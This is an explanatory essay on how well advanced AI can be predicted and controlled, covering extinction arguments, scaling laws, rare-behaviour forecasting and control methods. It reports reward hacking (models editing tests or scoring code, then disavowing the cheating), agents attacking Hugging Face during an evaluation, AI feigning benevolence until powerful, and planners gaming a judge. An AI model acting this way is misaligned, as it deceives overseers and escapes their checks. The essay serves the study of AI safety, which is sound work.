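Yudkowsky and Soares use the difference between actions and outcomes to support a much stronger forecast, which is that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's. They consider this an easy call, like predicting that an ice cube will melt in hot water, but consider exactly how the AI would defeat people a hard call. They make this forecast even though they describe the preferences of a mature AI as "practically impossible to predict", in a passage quoted in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025).

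It may seem inconsistent to say that nobody can predict what an AI will want but that anybody can predict the result. The two claims are consistent if we add some premises:

- Training gives the superintelligence preferences that its developers didn't intend.
- It acts on those preferences in the world at large, and not only in the tasks that people give it.
- For nearly all the preferences it might have, the best world it could create has no place for people.
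- None of its other preferences is strong enough to make it spare them.
- It is capable enough to overcome everyone who might resist, including other AI systems.
- Nobody discovers and corrects the problem while the AI is still weak enough to correct.

Given these premises, the forecast combines averaging and steering. Averaging over the possible preferences shows that the AI will very probably have preferences that are bad for people, just as a lottery ticket will very probably lose. Steering then makes it likely that the AI gets what it wants, so the outcome is likely to be bad for people. Being unable to predict the preferences in detail therefore doesn't weaken the forecast.

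We know that a lottery ticket will probably lose because we know how the lottery picks its numbers. If we know only that training produces unpredictable preferences, we can't say how many of the likely ones are dangerous. A dog breeder can't predict a puppy's exact temperament, but can predict that it will probably get on with people. Yudkowsky and Soares need a reason to think that training is more like a lottery than like breeding, and much of their case rests on a comparison with evolution. They argue that nobody could easily have predicted from how natural selection works that humans would enjoy ice cream.

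### Does training predict what an AI will want?

Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, reject the comparison. Natural selection can change only an organism's genes, which contain nothing that the organism learns during its life. Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, adjusts all the numbers that determine a network's behaviour. They think this is more like how a human brain learns. If a child grows up in a culture where everyone regards lending money at interest as immoral, we can reliably predict that the child will think so too.

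In a comment on the essay, a reader replies that changing every part of a network isn't the same as controlling every part precisely. Developers choose a fairly simple measure of error and a standard rule for reducing it, both of which could easily fit in an organism's DNA. They don't choose the value of each number in the network.

Another comment quotes a 1998 experiment in which researchers trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. A forecaster could have predicted the circles by looking carefully at the rewards, but would have predicted that the program would reach the goal if they knew only what the researchers wanted.

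This supports Barnett and colleagues' claim that behaviour can be predicted from training, but a forecaster has to look at what the training actually rewarded. Even that may not be enough to predict behaviour in new circumstances, because different goals can lead to the same behaviour during training. Thorstad describes a program that learned to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests, so it had also learned to pursue keys as a goal.

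Thorstad doubts that such mistakes will grow into catastrophic ones. He expects them to become rarer and less varied as systems get more capable and train in a wider range of situations, and he says that many of the known examples involve very simple systems. Researchers can test whether this holds for current models. Whether it also holds for a superintelligence depends on whether its training includes anything like a situation in which it could take control and nobody could stop it.

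The book says that methods for aligning an AI have to work on the first try once it could kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues think developers will be able to learn about that situation gradually, because there are many levels of power between a system that is easy to shut off and one that could take over the world. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but couldn't easily conquer anyone. The group expects problems to show up in AI systems at these levels while people can still fix them. A reader answers that people shouldn't expect to know where the point of no return is. In that case, gradual progress helps only if people stop well before that point or the problems show up early.

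### What would count as evidence against the forecast?

Barnett and colleagues' most general objection is that nobody can test the theory. If it predicts nothing about AI systems before superintelligence, they argue, no observation can count against it until it is too late. In November 2025, they wrote that millions of people used AI systems every day and rarely, if ever, caught them plotting to kill everyone.

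Yudkowsky and Soares say that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because developers have trained these systems to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that we could raise the same doubt about a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. They say the cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but without specific evidence of one, we should assume that the coworker is being generous.

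The book's supplementary material cites cases of models behaving badly, such as by cheating on coding tasks or attempting blackmail. Barnett and colleagues think these cases support the opposite conclusion, because cheating and blackmail are human vices rather than alien ones. It can also seem unfair to count bad behaviour as evidence for a theory but not good behaviour as evidence against it.

This can be reasonable, though. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has dangerous preferences. The forecaster expects the model to behave well in a test 95% of the time if its preferences are dangerous and 99% of the time if they aren't. Good behaviour should lower the forecaster's estimate only to 49%, while bad behaviour should raise it to 83%. Bad behaviour is stronger evidence because it is five times as likely if the preferences are dangerous, whereas good behaviour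 is almost equally likely either way.

But weak evidence adds up. If the model behaves well in 50 independent tests, the probability that its preferences are dangerous falls from 50% to about 11%. If it behaves well in all of them for the same reason, such as wanting to pass tests, the tests aren't independent, and 50 of them may be little more evidence than one. So to judge how much evidence millions of friendly conversations provide, we have to know whether the friendliness has a common cause that could disappear when the model becomes more powerful.

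Defenders of the book say that an argument about a future system can be sound without direct evidence from present ones. Some behaviour might not appear until systems are very capable, and critics may dismiss earlier demonstrations as artificial. This is a fair reply to a demand for examples of murderous superintelligence, but Barnett and colleagues say they make no such demand. They ask for a theory that makes successful predictions about the systems we have. The defenders could meet this request by naming in advance some results that would make them less confident, and saying how much less.

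### Many stories with the same ending

The second part of the book tells a story about a fictional AI called Sable. *One Extinction Scenario*, another of the book's online supplements, says that the story isn't a prediction, because even if each step is plausible, the whole path soon becomes very unlikely. If a story has five steps, and each has a 50% chance given the earlier ones, the whole story has a chance of 0.5^5, or about 3%.

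Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an ending can be likely even if each story that leads to it is unlikely, because many stories can lead to the same ending. If each of the five steps could go two equally likely ways, there are 32 possible stories, each with a chance of about 3%. If 24 of them end in disaster, the chance of disaster is 75%. It is therefore a mistake to reject the ending because the Sable story is far-fetched.

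To get the figure of 75%, however, a forecaster also has to count the eight stories that end well. Twenty different stories about disaster might show that disaster is likely if there are only 32 equally likely stories, but they would account for less than 1% of the probability if there were 3,200. Someone trying to write disaster stories could come up with twenty in either case.

The stories may also share a premise. Suppose that every path to disaster requires an AI with preferences that leave no place for people, and that a forecaster gives this a 30% chance. The chance of disaster then can't be more than 30%, however many stories there are. If 75% of the stories with such an AI end in disaster, the chance of disaster is 22.5%. Raising the 75% to 99%, perhaps by thinking of many more ways for the AI to win, raises the chance of disaster only to 29.7%.

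Critics can make the opposite mistake by splitting the argument into many premises and treating them as independent. If seven independent premises each have an 80% chance of being true, they are all true only 21% of the time. But premises about the same AI usually aren't independent. If all seven are true in exactly the same 80% of cases, the argument holds 80% of the time. This error can be avoided by estimating the probability of each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Thorstad notes that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out his argument about power-seeking AI this way.

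A premise's probability also limits the total probability of disaster only if every path to disaster requires that premise. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's preferences would be alien, but one reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay thinks that a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish preferences would be very dangerous too. If that is right, a forecaster who gives alien preferences a 30% chance should give the book's version of the disaster at most 30%, but could give disaster in general a higher probability.

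## How well can the behaviour of today's AI systems be predicted?

Researchers can forecast some averages for today's AI systems accurately, and can often estimate how frequently a system will misbehave in a way they have already thought of. They are much worse at predicting which abilities a new system will have, or exactly what it will do when it goes wrong. They can already check these forecasts against results, which they can't do for forecasts about superintelligence.

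### Smooth curves and uneven abilities

A language model learns by guessing the next piece of a text, and its *loss* measures how bad the guesses are. Researchers use *scaling laws* to predict the loss from the size of the model and the amount of text it trains on. The most common form is

loss = E + A/p^a + B/d^b,

where p is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and d is the amount of text. Researchers estimate the other five quantities from smaller models. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and text.

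Suppose the part of the loss above E is 1.0 today and falls by a fifth each time a developer uses ten times as much computation. It will be 0.8 after one tenfold increase, 0.64 after two and about 0.26 after six. A developer can calculate these values before paying for the larger model.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) pointed out that the loss of large models was predictable but their specific capabilities were not. Later research has qualified both claims.

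Even the loss is predictable only under certain conditions. The two most influential studies of scaling, from 2020 and 2022, disagreed about how to divide extra computation between parameters and text, and as a result developers trained early language models on too little text. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the trouble to hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as how much each step changes the network. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. They found no usable law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each size, a rough one with 64, and an accurate one only with 256. The scaling law therefore describes the best runs a developer can get, and a run with poorly chosen settings may have a much higher loss than the law predicts.

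Small errors also compound when a forecaster extends the curve. If the loss above E shrinks to 0.80 of its previous value at each step, but the forecaster estimates 0.82, the forecast of that loss will be about 16% too high after six steps.

Abilities are harder to forecast because a steady improvement in predicting text can produce a sudden improvement at a task. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a single mistake ruins the answer. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time solves 0.1% of such problems. At 80% per step it solves 11%, and at 95% it solves 60%. Someone who looked only at final answers would see almost no progress for a long time and then a jump. Measuring the individual steps can make some jumps disappear, but not all.

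Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published results on 46 tasks. Performance improved along a smooth, simple curve as the loss fell in only 18 of them, or 39%. In the other 28, performance jumped suddenly, got worse, rose and fell, was too noisy to extrapolate or showed no trend. Trends on the same task could also differ between studies. On a test of common-sense questions, one set of models improved smoothly while another got better and then worse, though the two set-ups differed in details as small as the number of answer choices.

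These are judgements about whether a simple curve fits known results, which is easier than forecasting unknown ones. However, the 39% figure comes from one collection of models and tasks, and better methods may raise it. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that task accuracy often follows simple laws when researchers control the training conditions. It adds that further training after the main run, which the formula leaves out, can shift performance substantially. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still calls reliable prediction of task performance a challenge.

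Lourie and colleagues (2026) rely on evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they reach the same loss, even if they differ in size and design. Once someone has tested one model, a forecaster can therefore predict what others with the same training data and loss will be able to do. This doesn't help with the first model to reach a lower loss than any before it, which is usually the one people most want to know about.

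### Forecasting something that hasn't happened yet

A developer might test a model on a thousand requests before releasing it to people who will send billions. A failure that happens once in a million requests will probably not show up in the test, but will happen thousands of times after release.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to get more information from a small test. A language model's answers involve chance, so the same request can get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. They therefore estimated each request's probability of producing a harmful answer, rather than recording only whether it did. They then extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities in the test to the highest probability in a much larger set of requests.

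The extrapolation uses a pattern from the statistics of extreme events. If *p* is the probability for the most dangerous request, −log *p* shrinks by about the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. In this invented example, it halves:

| Number of requests | Chance that the most dangerous one produces the harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
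| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10 |

A developer who sent each of the 1,000 test requests once would almost certainly see no harmful answers and might conclude that the model was safe.

Jones and colleagues first tried this on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all their settings, 72% were, and some of the misses were large. Underestimates are the more dangerous kind of error. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the assumption that all the requests followed a bell curve after a mathematical transformation.

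They also tested whether a model would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere, which are close to the behaviours that instrumental convergence predicts. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as telling the model to act as a medical assistant, and gave it questions with two possible actions. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 5 percentage points on average. Developers most need a forecast when no instructions in the test have pushed that probability above 50%. In those cases, the forecast was off by 14 points, compared with 18 for the simpler method.

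These are good forecasts of rare events, but like the sled dogs' forecast of breakfast, they depend on a regularity continuing. The test requests came from the same source as the later ones, whereas real users may send new kinds of request, and attackers change their requests when the old ones fail, much as the programs that beat KataGo did. The largest set was at most about a thousand times the size of the test, far short of billions. A model's choice between two written options may also not match what it does when it can act freely. Finally, forecasters have to name a behaviour before measuring it, so they can't use this method to predict a failure that nobody has thought of.

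### Predicting a model with a model

A copy of a language model can be used to predict the original very well. Given the same text, it computes the same probability for each possible next word, and Jones and colleagues used these probabilities to calculate the chance of a particular sentence without waiting for the model to write it. Predicting whether an answer will contain useful instructions takes more computation because the model could phrase them in many ways, so they had to collect 100 or 500 answers to each request and count how many contained such instructions.

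Asking a model what it would do may be a much less reliable way to predict its behaviour. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, reports that models that cheated on tasks disavowed such cheating when asked about it. METR wasn't testing whether models can predict their own behaviour, but a forecast based on those answers would have been wrong.

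One model's behaviour can also help predict another's, as weaker chess programs help predict the moves of stronger ones. Suppose two models both get a four-option question wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated and each wrong option were equally likely, they would choose the same wrong option a third of the time. If they agree more often than that, one model's mistake helps predict the other's. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models get larger and more capable. A forecaster might therefore learn something about a new model's mistakes from those of other models.

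### One behaviour, several goals

Knowing a system's goal could help a forecaster predict what it will do next, but the forecaster can't work out the goal from behaviour alone, even after watching the system for a long time. As Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) explains, what an agent does depends on both its goal and how well it pursues the goal, and many combinations of the two lead to the same behaviour.

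Suppose an agent always takes the action with the highest value of some quantity R. It may be a perfectly rational agent that wants R. It may be a perfectly irrational agent that wants as little R as possible but always chooses the worst action for that goal. Or it may want nothing and follow a fixed list of rules. All three agents would do the same thing in every situation, so nobody could tell them apart by watching what they do.

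The second agent seems absurd, but preferring the simplest explanation gives us little reason to reject it, because putting a minus sign in front of the goal and another in front of the reasoning makes the explanation hardly any longer. The true explanation may also not be the simplest, because describing a person's complicated wishes and particular weaknesses takes more space than saying that they want to do exactly what they do.

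In practice, people assume either an agent's goals or its competence to work out the other. Chess ratings measure skill because we assume that both players want to win. Dennett's strategy of treating something as a rational agent assumes that it is competent to find out what it wants. Such assumptions come from knowledge about people or about how a machine was built, and they are less reliable for a new kind of AI system.

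As long as an agent stays the same, a forecaster may not need to choose between explanations of its behaviour that fit equally well in every situation, because they make the same predictions. Their predictions differ when the agent becomes more capable. For example, a coding assistant that deletes the tests its program fails may be skilfully pursuing a perfect test score, or it may be trying to write working programs but have poor judgement. With more capability, it might hide the deletions better in the first case, but would stop making them in the second.

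### Steady errors and erratic ones

Inferring a goal from behaviour is harder still if the behaviour isn't consistent. Hägele and colleagues asked whether AI systems fail by steadily aiming at the wrong target or by doing something different each time. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

*Bias* is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and *variance* is how much its results differ from one another. *Error-incoherence* is variance's share of the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and close to 1 if hardly any of its error is consistent.

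For programming tasks, they checked which automatic tests a model's program passed. Suppose there are two tests and three models:

| Model | Passes test 1 | Passes test 2 | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| C | 99% | 99% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99% |

Error-incoherence measures how erratic a model's failures are, not how often it fails. Models A and B fail equally often, but a forecaster who has watched both knows which test A will fail next and can only guess for B. Model C has the highest error-incoherence of the three, but its results are easy to predict because it nearly always passes.

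The study tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The clearest result was that error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, on every kind of task where the study could measure it. Longer tasks are often harder, so the study also compared different attempts at the same question. When a model reasoned for longer than usual, its errors were more erratic than when it reasoned for less time, although its accuracy was about the same.

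The results for model size are mixed. As Qwen3 models got larger, up to 32 billion parameters, their errors on easy general-knowledge questions became more consistent. On the hardest questions, the errors became slightly more erratic or stayed the same, and the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, researchers trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks ended up closer to the right point, but their consistent error (bias) shrank faster than their erratic error (variance), so a larger share of the remaining error was erratic.

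Averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers averaged, but left bias unchanged. Averaging is easy with answers to quiz questions but often impossible with actions, such as sending an email.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures are more likely to look like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics objected to both the evidence and the inference. RobertM's *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that in most of the experiments, consistency stayed the same or improved as models got larger. It also objects to the definition of coherence, under which a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent, while a nearly perfect model can be extremely incoherent, as model C is. In a reply, one of the study's researchers agreed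 that "coherence" was a confusing name and that some of the writing had overstated the results' implications for superintelligence. Another reply defended the study on the grounds that two of its three main comparisons show errors becoming more erratic with intelligence, but one of those two is a survey of opinions about which animals, machines and organisations are intelligent or coherent.

The result about length also has a possible alternative explanation. According to *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the available answers than a short one can. The spread of answers would then come from the questions and reveal little about the models. This matters less for forecasting than for a theory of AI, because the failures would be just as hard to predict either way. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure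 modes* adds that the erratic errors have at least three different causes, so a forecaster who could tell the causes apart might be able to predict some of the errors.

Erratic failures also don't show that an agent is weak. A driver who takes a different wrong turn on every trip can still reach the airport every time. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, an earlier essay that inspired the study, pointed out that a system good enough at achieving outcomes is dangerous whether or not it is a "hot mess".

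Hägele and colleagues chose tasks for which, in their view, the models' training had rewarded roughly the right behaviour. They expect bias to dominate if training rewards the wrong behaviour, because a more capable model will then produce that behaviour more reliably.

### The right score by the wrong route

*Reward hacking* is scoring well on a task in a way its designers didn't intend. METR tested programming and AI research tasks on people and AI agents to make the tasks robust to cheating, then gave them to models. Recent models still cheated, often successfully. They changed the tests or the scoring code, got hold of an existing answer that the scorer used for checking, or found other loopholes.

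METR's precautions show that its staff expected some cheating. They hadn't foreseen the particular loopholes, or they would have closed them. This fits Vingean uncertainty, as long as the forecaster assumes the model's goal is a high score rather than the working program the designers intended.

Several explanations fit the cheating. METR rules out the possibility that the models don't understand what people want, because they describe it correctly when asked. It concludes that the models seem misaligned with the user's goals. That is plausible, but a model might also have learned to give the right answer in conversation and to maximise its score while working, without a single goal driving both behaviours.

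Researchers can forecast roughly which models will cheat more. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* tested five models from 2024 and 2025 in four situations, including one adapted from Palisade Research's test of whether a model will cheat at chess. OpenAI's o3 cheated by far the most, often even when told not to, which matched earlier findings by Palisade and METR. Predicting how a model will respond to a small change is harder. In one test in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), the cheating rate was 80% with the original instructions and 95% with an added request to use only methods the designer probably intended. The increase may be due to chance, but most people would have forecast a large drop.

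MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, also describes a stranger case at OpenAI. The company trained a model using a second network that scored its answers. This network gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the model learned to mention them. OpenAI then used some of its answers to train newer models, which also mentioned creatures excessively. Anyone familiar with reward hacking could have forecast that the model would learn to produce whatever scored well, but hardly anyone would have guessed goblins. Someone could have found this out in advance by comparing the scores of similar answers with and without goblins, but they would first have had to think of checking for them.

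In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking ability attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had assumed the agents were trying to steal the answers and had badly underestimated how many were involved.

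These assumptions show that an expert who knew what the agents had done could still be wrong about why. Cotra made them after the attack, so they don't show how well anyone could have forecast it. The general forecast that agents will look for unintended ways to score well was correct, but it would also have been correct if a single agent had quietly edited a test file. A company deciding what precautions to take needs to know whether to expect that or an attack like this one.

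## What do these limits mean for controlling advanced AI?

People can control a system without predicting its every action, but they need some other reason to expect its actions to be acceptable. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, draw this lesson from Deep Blue. Chess has far too many possible positions for its programmers to have stored a reply to each, and a machine that only repeated their choices wouldn't have beaten Kasparov. They had to give up knowing how Deep Blue would answer a particular attack on its king, but they had good reason to believe its moves would tend to lead to winning positions.

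Arbital's *Vingean reflection* explains that this belief came from understanding how Deep Blue searched through possible continuations. The programmers could see that it searched for wins and not for losses. But knowing which outcome a machine is searching for doesn't guarantee that it will reach it. Deep Blue was also searching for wins in 1996, when Kasparov beat it, and an improved version won the rematch in 1997.

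### Why a list of forbidden actions isn't enough

Engineers usually make a machine safe by imagining what could go wrong. The designers of a nuclear reactor anticipate valves failing and the core overheating, and make sure that neither causes a catastrophe. The designers of a toaster plan for bread, so the toaster may catch fire if someone puts a cloth in it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky use these examples to show that the method depends on foreseeing the circumstances, which is much harder for a system that works on many kinds of problem.

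The method is even less reliable with a capable agent, which may seek out the actions that the developers missed. Suppose an agent can do a job in 1,000 ways, 100 of which cause damage, and its developers identify and forbid 95 of those 100. If the agent picks at random from the remaining ways, the chance of damage is only 5 in 905, or about 0.6%. But suppose it always takes the quickest permitted way, and the ten quickest ways all cause damage because they skip precautions. If the developers were equally likely to miss any of the damaging ways, there is a 42% chance that they missed at least one of those ten, in which case the agent will take a damaging way.

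If the agent's best route is forbidden, it may therefore just take the next best one. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) notes that an agent whose tactic fails can revise its beliefs about the world and try another. This persistence is useful when a road is closed, but not when the obstacle is a safety rule. Models showed the same pattern on a small scale in METR's programming tasks, where they found loopholes that the testers hadn't closed.

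A system can get round a prohibition without planning to. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank that hides applicants' race from its mortgage algorithm, but the algorithm still rejects black applicants who are as well qualified as the white applicants it accepts. An auditor might discover that the algorithm relies on addresses in poor areas. These partly reveal race, so the algorithm can still discriminate without being given applicants' race directly.

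Prohibiting a harmful route to a goal can still work well if the next best route is harmless. Laws against particular acts prevent a lot of harm partly because most people have lawful ways to get what they want, and many wouldn't want to hurt anyone anyway.

Developers can also forbid an outcome instead of a list of actions. A rule such as "don't let anyone outside the company read these files" covers even ways of getting access that nobody has thought of. But Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that only a system that works out the consequences of its actions can follow such a rule. A toaster can't, because it can't foresee the consequences of toasting. Even a system that can follow the rule will do so only if its goal gives it a reason to.

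### Verifying the goal

Bostrom and Yudkowsky admit that checking a system's goal instead of its behaviour can sound absurd. They imagine an aircraft engineer who has no idea whether a plane will fly by flapping its wings, filling itself with helium or doing something else, but promises that it is very safe. They think people may have to accept this kind of assurance from the builders of a general AI, because people inspecting its design might be able to confirm that it searches for ethical solutions but not tell which ones it will find.

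An assurance that an AI system is safe is worth something only if it comes from a test that unsafe systems fail. An assurance without such a test has been compared to an alchemist's promise that the Philosopher's Stone will turn lead into gold. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a test, as long as the test may also reject some safe systems.

To verify an AI's goal, people need a precise description of an acceptable goal and a way to find the system's actual goal. Deep Blue's programmers had both, because the rules of chess define a win and the programmers had written the search themselves. Nobody writes a neural network's goal this way, and people can't determine it from the network's behaviour alone. Yudkowsky and colleagues add that an unsafe AI might imitate a benevolent one until it became powerful, since people would probably destroy it if they discovered it was unsafe. In that case,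 watching it behave well for longer wouldn't help much.

They do see one advantage in checking an AI's goal. A program runs on a computer chip, which is an almost perfectly predictable environment, so people may be able to guarantee what the program is trying to do even if they can't guarantee that it will succeed in the less predictable outside world. But an AI that is trying to cure a disease can still poison its patients by mistake, so the people who rely on it also need evidence that it is competent.

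### Approving a successor

A verified goal has to last, which is a problem if the system can rewrite itself or build a replacement. Yudkowsky and colleagues use Gandhi to illustrate why most agents would want to keep their goals. He doesn't want to kill people, so he would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to. But he can protect his goals this way only if he knows what the pill does. An AI might have to make a million changes to its own code without a disaster. If each change has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing one, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. To get this down to 1%, each change would have to be about a hundred times safer.

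An agent that approves a smarter successor is in the same position as Deep Blue's programmers. According to Arbital, it has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will perceive, what state it will be in or what it will do. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares (2015) ask how an agent can reason reliably about far more intelligent future versions of itself. This kind of reasoning is called Vingean reflection.

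One way is to prove a statement about all the successor's actions at once:

for every action *b*, if the successor takes *b*, then *b* is acceptable.

A school could use a program to order supplies from an account containing £1,000. Before each order, the program compares the price with the balance, and it cancels the order if the price is higher. We can prove that it will never spend more than £1,000, even though we don't know whether it will buy paper or paint. The proof covers every order, so it doesn't depend on which ones the program places. It would still work if someone replaced the program with one much better at finding bargains, as long as the check stayed in place.

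#### The trouble with trusting your own proofs

The proof is harder when the successor decides for itself what is acceptable. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the difficulty in 2013. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, within some formal system of mathematics, that the action is safe. It wants to build a smarter successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system. Although the agent doesn't know what the successor will do, it knows that the successor will prove each action safe before taking it.

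To conclude that those actions are safe, the agent has to prove that whatever the system proves about safety is true. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. If a system can prove "if S is provable here, then S is true", then it can already prove S. So a system that could prove this for every statement of the form "action *b* is safe" could prove that every action is safe, including dangerous ones. This is called the *Löbian obstacle*. As LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains, it means that an agent can't trust a successor just because the successor proves things from the same axioms.

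The agent could approve a successor that uses a weaker system of mathematics, because a stronger system can sometimes prove that a weaker one is reliable. But that successor could approve only a still weaker one, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

Trusting the successor without a reason causes a different problem. Suppose an agent has to press a button but can do it on any day. Each morning it decides to wait until tomorrow, because its future self will make sure the button gets pressed. Its future self reasons the same way, so it never presses the button. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the procrastination paradox. It adds that the existing results on Vingean reflection cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that look for a good enough option rather than the best one.

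These results matter less for today's AI systems, which don't prove that an action is safe before taking it. The people who approve a new model also don't have to use the model's formal system. They can rely on strong evidence, as people do when hiring a surgeon who knows more than they do. But the results show that an AI with an acceptable goal and excellent reasoning might still be unable to fully guarantee that its successor is safe.

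In the more recent *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues that people can prove properties of a self-modifying program if every modification has to come with a proof. This suits properties that people can define exactly, such as the school's spending limit. No one has such a definition of "good for humanity", so developers use measurable substitutes. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that a system's performance on the true objective can fall because the substitute differs from it, even though the system's goals never change. A successor that is worse in this way would still pass every check.

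### Limiting what a system can affect

If people can't verify a system's goal, they can try to limit how much difference the goal makes. Deep Blue could have had any goal without endangering anyone, because it could only choose chess moves. A program with a £500 prepaid card can't spend more than that, however clever it is. Yampolskiy calls such methods *capability control*, and calls methods that work on the goal *motivational control*.

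People can set such a limit without knowing the system's goals, but they need to know every way the system can affect the world. That is why Arbital's example of the tic-tac-toe program that turns its circuits into a radio is troubling. The limit also applies only to the quantity being measured. Someone who knows that a program can't spend more than £500 still doesn't know what it will buy, and £500 is enough to hire somebody to do harm.

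OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a current use of this approach. The company says it can't yet fully rely on its models' alignment to prevent harm, so it trains its most advanced models without live internet access. But it also says the Hugging Face attack showed that developers shouldn't rely on isolation alone for very capable models.

It is harder to keep a tightly limited AI useful. A medical AI can't cure anyone without affecting the world, even if it only gives advice that doctors act on. Yampolskiy reports general agreement that capability control is at best a temporary measure for superintelligence. That seems right for a system that people want to use widely, but they might be able to keep tight limits on one with a narrow job, such as designing a better battery, for as long as they use it.

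### Judging a plan

People can also let a system propose a plan, then decide for themselves whether to carry it out. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Most people would need a long series of divisions to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but they could check the answer, 83 × 97, with one multiplication. If plans were this easy to check, a weaker mind could safely use a much stronger one.

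To judge a plan, a person needs to know what a good plan looks like and what this one will lead to. An eleventh-century builder, for example, couldn't have judged a sketch of an air conditioner. If people reject every AI plan they don't understand, they will stay safe from bad plans but also miss some good ones. If they accept plans because the AI's earlier ones worked, they are relying on its record rather than their own judgement of the plan.

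Rejecting a good plan usually does less harm than accepting a bad one that looks good. Suppose a judge wrongly approves 1% of bad plans. An honest but careless planner who submits a bad plan will get it approved 1% of the time. A planner who wants a bad plan approved and can predict the judge could consider 1,000 bad plans and submit one of the ten or so that the judge would approve. The judge is the same, but this planner's bad plan has far more than a 1% chance of approval. Similarly, KataGo's record against ordinary opponents was a poor guide to how it would do against opponents trained to exploit its weaknesses.

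The planner doesn't have to be dishonest for this to happen. If developers train it to produce plans that judges like, training will favour any feature that impresses judges, whether or not it makes the plan better. Hilton and Irving (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, warn that once AI systems match or exceed people at many tasks, people may find it difficult to judge their actions efficiently, which would make human feedback less useful for training them. They discuss having another superhuman system point out flaws in a system's answers. People may be able to confirm a flaw that they would never have found, but this only helps if people can recognise the flaws that matter when shown them.

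### Building systems to be predictable

Designers can give up some performance to make a system easier to predict. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare this with the legal principle that judges should follow earlier decisions. A slightly worse rule that everyone can rely on may be more useful than a better one that nobody expected, because people can write contracts only if they know how courts will treat them. In the same way, a delivery robot that always takes the same path may be slower than one that picks the best path each time, but people will know which path to keep clear.

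Predictability can also be a weakness. Anyone who can predict what an airport's luggage scanner will miss can get a weapon past it. So designers have to decide who should be able to predict a system, and what about it should be predictable. For example, a chess program could play brilliant moves that no one expects and still always finish within an hour.

However, people can predict all of a system's choices unaided only if it is no better than they are at choosing. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a similar restriction for AI as a whole, with limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The company's reason, quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, is that something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control, even if it is perfectly aligned. The limits could rise as people become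 more capable and more confident in the safety methods.

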